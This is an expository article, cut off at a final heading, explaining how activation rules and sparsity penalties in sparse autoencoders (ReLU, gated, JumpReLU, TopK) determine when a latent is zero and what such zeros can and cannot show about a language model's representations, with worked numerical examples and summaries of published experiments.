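# How activation functions and thresholds in sparse autoencoders fix what zero means

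## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what its zeros could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model holds a vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word), called the layer's activation on that token. The individual numbers in this vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name. The SAE turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the few that are not. Each position in the long list is called a latent, and researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that give it high values. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one latent for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences.

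Every zero in an SAE's output comes from a mathematical rule that the SAE's designers picked, and different designers have picked different rules. It is therefore unclear whether a zero reflects the model or the rule. When a latent is labelled "Arabic" and is zero on a token, it seems natural to conclude that the token is not Arabic, or at least that the model does not treat it as Arabic. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) builds this reading into its definition of an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

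### Activations as sums of directions

The reason to expect a short list of non-zero entries at all is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into its current form. A feature, in the sense used here, is a property that the model is supposed to represent, such as being in Arabic or being about dogs, whether or not any latent captures it. On this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation x is a weighted sum of these directions:

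x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. A passage involves only a few of the many things text can be about, so most of the f's are zero.

This sparsity also allows a network to store more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues call this storage superposition. It causes interference because the directions overlap a little, so one strongly present feature looks like the weak presence of several others.

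Elhage and colleagues open their paper with a toy network that had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave directions to the two most important and none to the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the example shows that an input can contain features that have no counterpart inside the network.

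The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are single directions, is doubtful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE's design still relies on this assumption, because its decoder can only produce a sum of directions.

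### Encoder, rule and decoder

An SAE has to find both the directions and the strengths from activations alone, without anyone supplying a list of features. It computes three things in turn:

s = E(x − b) + c

z = σ(s)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent. A latent's score, usually called its pre-activation, is its row multiplied by the shifted activation, plus the latent's bias, an entry of c. The activation rule σ then turns the scores into the latents' activations, and a latent is active when its activation is greater than zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds the results to give the reconstruction, x̂. The columns of D together form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao,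 Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) went up to 16 million latents for GPT-4.

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE has learned. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) instead defines a feature as a ground-truth concept that the model operates on, and a latent as a learned direction that may encode such a feature. Training does not guarantee that a latent matches a feature.

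Training aims for a faithful reconstruction with few active latents. The loss therefore contains the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and designers keep the number of active latents low through either a penalty or the activation rule itself. The classic choice is an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the activations' sizes. It gives a total loss of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ and also shrinks the activations that survive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a dictionary of fixed size, more sparsity typically means a less faithful reconstruction. The researcher sets this trade-off by choosing λ or an equivalent setting. Neither part of the loss rewards a latent for being zero exactly when some feature is absent. Training favors a zero whenever it means one fewer active latent without much more reconstruction error.

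The encoder is also deliberately weak. Recovering a sparse list exactly from a shorter vector is NP-hard, so the language model is surely not doing it, and Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access. But the weakness limits what the encoder can recover, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) quantify this limit in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish features that are stored linearly, as in the sum above, from features that a linear read-out (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) can also measure. Suppose at most k out of m possible features are present at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover them all. With linear read-outs, the number required grows roughly with k² instead of k, and adding a bias and an activation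 function does not help much. A layer can therefore store more features than any encoder of the SAE's kind could measure accurately.

What remains is the choice of σ. Four rules account for the dictionaries at issue here:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and replaces every other score with zero.
- A gated SAE determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active.
- JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold that the latent has learned for itself, and otherwise outputs zero.
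- TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and replaces all the others with zero.

### Four readings of a zero

Suppose again that the Arabic latent is zero on some token. Someone who reports this could mean any of four things:

1. The rule output zero for this latent.
2. The latent's score was low.
3. The model does not represent the feature at this layer and token.
4. The input lacks the concept.

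Only the rule's output is directly visible in the SAE's code. Each further claim needs an additional assumption.

Inferring a low score from a zero requires the fewest assumptions under ReLU, where a zero means that the score was not positive. Under JumpReLU, a zero can also occur when the score is positive but below the threshold. Under TopK, the score can be any size, as long as k other latents scored higher. Inferring from a zero that the feature is absent therefore assumes that, on every token, the rule's boundary is close to the level at which the feature stops being present.

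Concluding from a low score that "the model does not represent the feature here" requires much more, including the assumption that this latent covers the whole feature. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic latent was zero on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but that another latent specific to Arabic script was active on those same tokens. The model's activation evidently carried the information that the text was Arabic, and the dictionary had split the feature between latents.

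The assumption that theorists tend to write down does not cover this case. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), for example, assumes that a latent is non-zero only if its feature is. This licenses the step from an active latent to a present feature. Reading absence from a zero needs the converse, that the latent is active whenever the feature is present, and the assumption says nothing about that. (Even the assumption as stated fails in practice, as the paper concedes, because of non-orthogonal features and of absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a more general one.)

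An experimenter can check both directions with synthetic data, because the features present in each input are known, as they are not in real language models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, treating each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which that feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent is active, so misleading zeros lower recall.

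A low score can also result from the read-out. In the framework of Garg and colleagues, the measured value of a feature is its own contribution plus a contribution from every other feature present, each in proportion to the overlap between that feature's direction and the read-out. If an overlap is negative, the other feature lowers the score. A zero can also come from a dead latent, which is no longer active on any input, so its zero carries no information about the token. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and 7% died in their largest SAE with them.

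Lee and colleagues argue that a claim such as "the model does not represent the feature" is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Their best example is a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Someone who tested only for colour might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a description, it is unclear what their absence from the model would mean.

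The last step, from the model to the input, assumes that the model represents every concept the input contains. This assumption fails in the toy network with three features missing, and it can also fail in large language models. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, researchers found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations of relations whose members often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer pairings, such as company and CEO.

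This step also depends on the label. Peng and colleagues describe a basic way to produce one, which is to show a language model texts on which the latent is high and texts on which it is low, and ask what the high ones share. The answer can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" received a high interpretability score. Given that label, the unit's zero on "please stop" would look like a failure to detect the word, though only the label implies that the unit should respond to it.

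An experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests that a zero does not reliably mean a concept is missing. They compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add adjectives, such as "yellow", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically sent between 20% and 60% of the original latents to zero, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel and one would expect the adjective only to add latents. Some of these zeros may be correct, because the adjective may change what the model represents at the noun. But in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer when the researchers applied the same SAE there. For those at least, a zero at one layer is poor evidence that the model never represented the feature.

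### Six latents on two tokens

A small example lets us compare the rules on identical scores. It has six latents, P to U, whose decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one. Each encoder row equals the matching decoder direction and the biases are zero, so a latent's score is how far the activation extends along its direction. Gao and colleagues start training from encoder rows that match the decoder in this way, but training can move them apart. Real dictionaries have more latents than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The example leaves out the resulting interference so that any difference between two rules comes from the rules themselves.

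| Latent | Score on token A | ReLU output on A | Score on token B | ReLU output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| U | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

A plain ReLU leaves five latents active on A and four on B, so their L0 values are 5 and 4. All three zeros stand for negative scores, and they account for the entire reconstruction error. On A, the lost component along U makes up 0.25 of a squared length of 11.67, or about 2%. On B, the lost components along T and U make up 0.05 of 1.00, or 5%. In a network that stores two features in opposite directions, as the toy network did, a negative score for one can mean that the other is present.

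R has the same score on both tokens, but it ranks third on A and first on B. ReLU does not depend on rank, so it outputs 0.9 for R on both tokens.

T's feature could be absent from token A even though T scores 0.1 there. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that ReLU removes negative values but not small positive ones, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that when a latent's feature is absent, its score will often be low but not negative. Between A and B, P's score falls by 2.8 and T's by 0.2, but P stays active and T does not. A comparison based only on which latents are active would therefore show T as the only difference between the two tokens.

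## How ReLU dictionaries shrink activations and move the zero boundary

Under a plain ReLU, five of the six latents stayed active on token A. The L1 penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also shrinks the activations of those that remain. A calculation with a single latent shows why the two effects occur together.

### One latent under the penalty

Because the decoder directions in the six-latent example are perpendicular and of length one, a latent's activation z affects the squared error only through the term (s − z)², where s is the latent's score. With the penalty added, the best activation is the one that minimizes

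(s − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0.

The slope of this expression is 2(z − s) + λ, which is zero at z = s − λ/2. If s is below λ/2, that value is negative and so out of bounds. The slope is then positive from z = 0 onwards, and the minimum is at zero. The solution is therefore

z = max(s − λ/2, 0).

The λ/2 comes from the balance between the penalty and the squared error. As z rises from zero, the penalty grows by λ per unit, while the squared error falls by 2(s − z) per unit, a rate that shrinks as z approaches s. The two rates are equal when z is λ/2 below s, and raising z further increases the total loss. If the score s is below λ/2, any increase from zero raises the loss, so z stays at zero. The same λ therefore zeroes every latent scoring below λ/2 and lowers every other latent by λ/2.

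With λ = 1, the example changes as follows:

| Latent | Score on A | Output on A, λ = 1 | Score on B | Output on B, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| U | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Three latents remain active on A and only R on B. Eight of the twelve outputs are now zero, up from three, and five of those eight had positive scores. The reconstruction error rises from 2% to 10% of the squared length on A, and from 5% to 44% on B. More than half of this error comes from latents that are still active (0.75 of 1.17 on A, 0.25 of 0.44 on B). The same amount is subtracted from each of them, so the weaker ones lose a larger share of their size. On A, P loses 17% and R loses 56%.

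The zeros also depend on the researcher's choice of λ, which doesn't change the language model's activations. At λ = 0.5 the boundary is 0.25, so latent S becomes active on token A and latent Q on token B. At λ = 2 the boundary is 1, so token B has no active latents.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction for a single feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength. The result does not depend on how often the feature occurs. Their loss divides the squared error by the activation's dimension d, so the subtraction becomes λd/2, and they point out that the SAE would lose any feature weaker than that. With their experimental settings, λ = 0.002 and d = 512, the subtraction is about 0.51. Other papers scale the loss differently, so λ values are not comparable across papers. They also note the parallel with the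 lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty, whose name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

Penalizing the number of active latents would avoid the subtraction that L1 causes, but *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, explains that this penalty provides no useful gradient for training. The paper also describes how training could lower the L1 penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoder directions correspondingly long, without changing the reconstruction or which activations are zero. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions at one.

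### The encoder's bias as a hidden threshold

The formula gives the best activation for each input separately. A trained encoder instead applies the same row of weights and the same bias to every input, so any subtraction has to come from that row and bias.

In the example, setting every bias to −0.5 instead of 0 makes the ReLU reproduce the λ = 1 columns exactly. S's score on token A drops from 0.4 to −0.1, so its latent is zero even though the activation extends 0.4 along S's direction. A zero still means that the score is not positive, but the score now includes the bias.

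In real dictionaries the boundary need not be λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show where it lies by rewriting the encoder. Let m be the length of a latent's encoder row, c its bias, and the projection the distance that the activation extends along the row's direction. The score is m × projection + c, which is positive only if the projection exceeds

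t = −c/m.

A latent in a ReLU dictionary is active only when the projection exceeds t, and its activation is then m × (projection − t). Each latent therefore has a threshold, even though the dictionary's designers never specified one, and the encoder measures the latent's strength from that same threshold.

The bias settles where the slopes of the loss's two terms cancel. On each input where the latent is active, the penalty pushes the bias down with a constant slope of λ, and the reconstruction term pushes it up with a slope of twice the amount still missing along the latent's decoder direction. Inputs on which the latent is clearly zero contribute nothing, because a small change in the bias leaves the latent at zero. The slopes therefore cancel when the missing amount, averaged over the inputs where the latent is active, equals λ/2. A fully trained encoder need only fall short by λ/2 on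 average, whereas the exact solution does so on every one of these inputs.

Interference also pushes training toward a lower bias, because it can make a latent's score positive when the latent's feature is absent. In a toy model in *Jumping Ahead*, a ReLU with no further adjustment lets these scores through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but also reduces every true activation by the same amount.

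The gated SAE paper puts numbers on a similar case. When the feature is absent, the projection follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the feature is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. The table shows what three boundaries would do, with m = 1:

| Boundary t | Active although the feature is absent | Zero although the feature is present | Output at a projection of 2 |
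|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.01% | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.5 |

Only a boundary at 0 gives the correct strengths, but it makes the latent active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Rescaling does not correct the strengths when the boundary is higher. With a boundary of 1 and a scale factor of m = 2, the encoder correctly outputs 2 for a projection at the average strength of 2, but it doubles deviations from that average, so a projection of 1.5 gives 1 and 2.5 gives 3.

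Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that they never tested this toy model and that it "could be totally off". The model also assumes that the feature is present on half of all inputs, far too often for a sparse feature. If the feature were present on one input in a hundred and the boundary were at 1, about 94% of the latent's activations would be false positives. A clean latent would need a higher boundary, which would miss more occurrences of the feature. But L1 may not push the boundary that high, because it penalizes small false activations very little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that ReLU latents therefore end up with a boundary in the region where true and false activations mix. This would explain why strong activations are usually clean and those near zero are noisy, a common observation that they illustrate with the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues.

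### When the penalty produces a zero

Shrinkage alone does not set an active latent to zero. P's activation on token A is 2.5 when it should be 3.0, but P is still active, so a list of active latents correctly includes it. Multiplying every activation by a constant to undo the shrinkage would not change that list.

The same pressure does create zeros for weak instances. Many features vary in strength, and their latents are active on strong occurrences and zero on those below the boundary. P, for example, scores 3.0 on A and 0.2 on B. Someone who compared the two tokens by their active latents would conclude that P and Q were present on A and absent on B, although both have positive scores on both tokens. Wright and Sharkey's calculation implies that a latent is of no use to the SAE if its feature is always weak. Their SAEs had between 6 and 422 dead latents out of 2,048, depending on the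 layer. Latents also die for other reasons, so these counts do not show how many features the penalty eliminated.

Shrinkage can also lead to a false absence when the reader adds a cutoff. Suppose a monitoring tool ignores activations below 0.5 to avoid noise. R's true strength of 0.9 is well above this cutoff, but its activation is 0.4, so the tool would report R as absent from both tokens. A cutoff chosen for one value of λ will generally be wrong for a dictionary trained with another. Shrinkage also means that an experimenter who subtracts R's contribution from token A removes only 0.4 and leaves 0.5 behind.

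### Measurements of shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and looked for shrinkage by comparing the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. The SAEs averaged 13 to 81 active latents per token. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were 84% to 89% as long as the originals, and in the last layer they were 99.5%.

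This ratio overstates the problem somewhat. A reconstruction that leaves something out is usually shorter than the original, even when every active latent has the right size. Under the plain ReLU, the reconstruction of token B has 97% of the original length although nothing has shrunk. The gated SAE paper therefore uses a different measure, γ, which is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

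γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂·x

An SAE whose reconstructions are incomplete but not systematically too small has a γ of 1. For the two example tokens together, γ is 1 under the plain ReLU and 0.78 with λ = 1.

Real dictionaries can be just as biased. For the attention output in layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a γ of 0.715 for a ReLU dictionary with 10.8 active latents on average. γ rose as they lowered the penalty, reaching 0.895 at 330 active latents. Gated dictionaries at the same site stayed between 0.99 and 1.04. Results for the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) are less consistent. At layer 20, the six ReLU dictionaries with at least 88% of latents alive had γ values from 0.77 to 0.88. In five others, at most 36% were alive, and γ ranged from 0.95 to 2.18. The dictionaries that trained well clearly shrink activations,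 but other faults can evidently affect γ too.

Both groups also tried to repair the shrinkage after training. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and trained only these factors and the decoder's offset, without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6% on average. They also spliced the reconstructions into Pythia and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The repair removed 16% of the increase in perplexity that the original SAE had caused. Training the decoder directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%, and none of these repairs changed which latents were active.

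Wright and Sharkey also used the repair to check the constant subtraction. If the one-feature formula holds in a full dictionary, fine-tuning should raise all latents by about the same amount, regardless of their strength or frequency. At layer 5, the rise had almost no correlation with the log of a latent's average strength (−0.08), but it had a correlation of 0.57 with the log of how often the latent was active. Controlling for frequency revealed a correlation of 0.38 with strength too. The derivation seems to capture part of what happens but miss the effects of latents on one another. Wright and Sharkey also describe a kind of underestimation that the penalty does not cause. Interference adds noise to the encoder's input, and noise in a regression's input lowers the learned coefficient. They expect this to affect rare features most, and adjusting the decoder cannot correct it.

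Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of ReLU dictionaries for a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and offset for the activation strengths. This eliminated the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the improvement that gated dictionaries offered. They attribute the rest to better directions. If they are right, the penalty also distorts what a ReLU dictionary's latents detect, and correcting the size of the activations cannot undo that.

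Gao and colleagues isolated the activation sizes more completely. They ran an SAE, recorded which latents were active on each input, and then searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimized squared error, keeping the other latents at zero and the decoder fixed. In ReLU dictionaries, this refinement raised the activations on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had been shrinking them. In TopK dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty, it changed individual activations without raising or lowering them on average. Refinement reduced the error in both kinds of dictionary but closed only part of the gap between them.

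These results all date from 2024. Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, repeats the refinement test on a small synthetic model that represents 32 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on this model, then used 5,000 held-out activations to compare an L1 dictionary averaging 4.23 active latents with a TopK dictionary that had exactly 4. Refinement closed 91.2% of the L1 dictionary's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by 22.5% on average. It changed the TopK dictionary's activations by an average of −0.05%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

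The 91% drop in error is weaker evidence of shrinkage than it looks, because the TopK dictionary's error also fell, by 64.8%, with no shrinkage to correct. With four active latents in eight dimensions, refinement can freely adjust the reconstruction along about half of the dimensions, so it will reduce errors from almost any source. Refinement also moved the activations strongly upward for L1 but not for TopK, which is better evidence of shrinkage. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in language models, though the size of the effect in Bal's toy model may not carry over to them.

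### Zeros that depend on the penalty

Refinement keeps every zero in place, so it cannot show whether the zeros were right. Another experiment by Wright and Sharkey bears more directly on that question. In some of their fine-tuning runs, they trained parts of the encoder without the penalty. The number of active latents rose drastically in each of these runs, even when they trained only the latents' scaling factors and the encoder's biases. The encoder's weights were unchanged, and a positive scaling factor cannot make a zero latent active, so the new activations must have come from the biases.

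Many of the original zeros had therefore depended on the penalty keeping the biases low. Wright and Sharkey saw this as a reason to leave the encoder unchanged, since a dictionary with so many active latents is of little use for interpretation. The experiment does not show how many of the new activations marked real occurrences of a feature. Some were probably weak instances that the old boundary had cut off, and others were probably interference that helped the reconstruction.

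## How gated and JumpReLU dictionaries give each latent its own threshold

In a ReLU dictionary, a latent's bias sets both its activation threshold and the point from which the encoder measures its strength. Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries use separate parameters for the two, so a latent can have a high threshold and still keep its full strength when it activates. In both designs, a sparsity penalty determines where the threshold lies.

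### A gate and a magnitude

A gated SAE computes two scores for each latent, one for whether it is active and one for how strongly. With w for the latent's encoder row, they are

g = w·(x − b) + a

s = ρ w·(x − b) + c

The gate score g and the magnitude score s share the row w but have separate biases, a and c. Training also learns the positive scale factor ρ. If g is above zero, the latent's activation is s, or zero if s is negative. If g is zero or below, the activation is zero whatever s is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the design, also tried a more general version that gives each score its own row, but got slightly worse results.

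The gate is awkward to train. A small change in a almost never changes whether g is positive, so the squared error has no slope with respect to a. The loss of a gated SAE therefore has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ max(g, 0) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term of the loss is the usual squared error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores, not on the activations themselves. This penalty alone would close every gate, so the third term, the auxiliary loss, counteracts it. The auxiliary loss decodes the positive gate scores as if they were activations and penalizes the difference between the result, x̂_gate, and x. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot change the dictionary's directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let it train the decoder as well, fidelity dropped, which suggests that the L1 penalty does harm when it affects more than the gates.

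The auxiliary loss adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the competing ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents. Even so, for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a gated dictionary with 12.3 active latents on average and a ReLU dictionary with 27.8 both recovered about 97% of the model's predictive performance. On this scale, 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it intact. The researchers concede that part of the gap in active latents may come from the many weakly active latents in ReLU dictionaries, which a user could prune.

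### Why the penalty still affects the zeros

The second and third terms are the loss of an ordinary L1 dictionary with a fixed decoder, whose activations are the positive gate scores. The gate's bias a gets its gradient from these two terms alone, so it settles as a ReLU latent's bias does, at the point where the auxiliary reconstruction falls short by λ/2 on average along the latent's direction.

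In the six-latent example, the best gate score is max(s − λ/2, 0), like the best activation under L1, so with λ = 1 the gate is closed for every latent that scores below 0.5. This gives the same eight zeros as the L1-penalized ReLU. The magnitude path has no penalty, so P, Q and R are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9 on token A.

The gated design removes the L1 penalty's shrinkage from the latents' strengths but leaves it in the gate, where only the sign matters. The penalty can therefore still bias which latents are zero. Gated dictionaries achieve a γ near 1, which shows that active latents have the right size on average but is no evidence about the gates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, when discussing their toy feature, that the L1 penalty still acts on the boundary in a real gated SAE.

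For that toy feature, a latent with its boundary at 1 and its strength measured from 0 outputs the correct 2 for an occurrence of average strength, but its error rates are the same as those of a ReLU with the same boundary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hope that weak activations will be cleaner in gated dictionaries, because raising the boundary no longer distorts the strengths. If so, the higher boundary that makes the activations cleaner also produces more false zeros.

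### A gated SAE as a JumpReLU SAE

With a shared row, the two scores are really one. The gate is open when

w·(x − b) > −a.

Multiplying both sides by ρ and adding c turns the left side into s:

s > c − ρa.

The latent therefore outputs s if s exceeds θ = c − ρa, and zero otherwise. This is the JumpReLU rule with threshold θ. If θ is negative, the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU. In the example, ρ = 1, c = 0 and a = −0.5, so θ is 0.5.

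If ρ were 2 instead, θ would be 1, but every score would also double, so the same latents would be zero. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. The first inequality also shows that, as long as θ is positive, which tokens get a zero depends only on the row w and the gate's bias a, not on ρ or c. The bias a depends entirely on the L1 penalty and the auxiliary loss.

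### Training a threshold that has no gradient

A JumpReLU SAE drops the second path and learns θ directly. Its rule is

z = s·H(s − θ),

where H is the Heaviside step function, which equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own positive θ. The loss in *Jumping Ahead*, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced these dictionaries, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The last term charges λ for each active latent, however strong, so it causes no shrinkage.

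A latent's activation can now be zero or more than θ, but nothing in between, so a small change in the language model's activation can make a latent jump from zero to just above θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried about this in gated SAEs, because the language model has no such step functions and a more flexible encoder might overfit. They found no sign of overfitting, but the dictionary still introduces the jump.

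A latent is zero for every score below θ, however negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, object that this discards half of any contrast the model represents as two ends of one direction. In their example, a latent from a dictionary that allows negative activations is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A JumpReLU latent with the same scores would be zero on "woman", even though the model represents something definite there. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a bidirectional JumpReLU to preserve both ends of such contrasts.

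The new loss has no usable slope with respect to θ. Raising θ from 0.500 to 0.501 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, unless a score lies between the two values. The penalty has no slope for the encoder and decoder either, so training adjusts them only to improve reconstruction, and sparsity depends on the thresholds.

The average loss over all tokens does have a slope. If θ rises by a tiny amount δ, a share p(θ)δ of tokens have scores that the boundary passes, where p is the probability density of the latent's score. Each of these tokens saves λ, because the latent is now zero, but loses whatever the latent contributed to the reconstruction. The slope of the average loss is therefore

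(E[I | s = θ] − λ) p(θ), with I = 2θ d·(x − x̂).

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, and E[I | s = θ] is the average of I over tokens where the latent scores exactly θ.

Almost no tokens in a batch score exactly θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step function when computing the output but substitutes a different derivative when computing gradients. The true derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. They replace it with a rectangle of width ε and height 1/ε centered on the threshold. Each token whose score lies within ε/2 of θ then contributes (I − λ)/ε to the gradient, and all other tokens contribute nothing. The average over a batch estimates the slope above. Shapes other than a rectangle gave similar results.

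If the window width ε is too small, few tokens fall inside the window and the estimates are noisy, but a larger ε includes tokens that are not really at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose ε = 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Their batches had 4,096 tokens, so about 4p(θ) tokens per batch fall in the window on average, where p(θ) is the density at the threshold. If that density were 0.1, the average would be two tokens in every five batches.

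This procedure also limits which errors training can correct. In the paper's pseudocode, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction receive gradients only from tokens on which the latent is active, and its threshold receives gradients only from tokens within the window. If a feature is present but its latent scores well below θ, that token has no effect on the latent's own parameters, so the false zero can persist indefinitely even if it raises the reconstruction error.

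### Gain and price at the boundary

Training stops moving a threshold when the slope is zero. As long as some scores fall near θ, this requires

E[I | s = θ] = λ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the two sides as the competing rates at which reconstruction error grows and the number of active latents falls as θ rises. For this to balance the gain from keeping a latent against the penalty for it, the average of I must equal the reduction in squared error from keeping a latent that scores θ.

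Let r be what remains of the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset and the contributions of the other active latents. Without the latent, the squared error is ‖r‖². With the latent at strength θ, it is ‖r − θd‖². Since d has length one, the reduction is

‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ d·r − θ².

Whether I equals this reduction in error depends on how much of the latent's contribution x̂ includes at the jump. If x̂ included none of it, I would be 2θ d·r, which is too large by θ². If x̂ included all of it, I would be 2θ d·r − 2θ², which is too small by θ². An appendix to the paper sets H(0) to ½, so x̂ includes half of the contribution and I exactly equals the reduction in error.

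Latents are never half-active in actual training, but training arrives at the same value. The latent contributes to x̂ on tokens just above the threshold but not on tokens just below it. If a narrow window around the threshold contains equal numbers of both, the two errors of θ² cancel.

With perpendicular directions, as in the six-latent example, the other latents contribute nothing along d, so d·r equals the score θ. The gain is 2θ² − θ² = θ², and setting it equal to the price gives

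θ = √λ.

Leaving out a latent with score s adds s² to the squared error, while keeping it adds a penalty of λ, so keeping it lowers the loss only if s exceeds √λ. Without the factor of one half, the formula would wrongly give √(λ/2). Zhu and colleagues derive the same rule, known in signal processing as hard thresholding, as one step of a standard optimization algorithm. Their threshold is √(2λ) because their loss contains half the squared error.

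With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5:

| Latent | Score on A | L1 output on A, λ = 1 | JumpReLU output on A, λ = 0.25 | Score on B | L1 output on B, λ = 1 | JumpReLU output on B, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
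| U | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The same latents are zero as under the L1 penalty, but the three nonzero latents on A keep their full strengths. The reconstruction error falls from 10% to under 4% of the squared length on A and from 44% to 19% on B. All of the remaining error comes from latents that are zero.

The two boundaries coincide only when the penalty coefficients are matched, as they are here. The L1 boundary is λ/2 because only the first small amount of a latent's activation has to reduce reconstruction error by more than it adds in penalty. The L0 boundary is √λ because the whole activation has to reduce the error by more than the fixed penalty λ. Halving the boundary therefore means halving λ under L1 and dividing it by four under L0.

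### What moves the boundary

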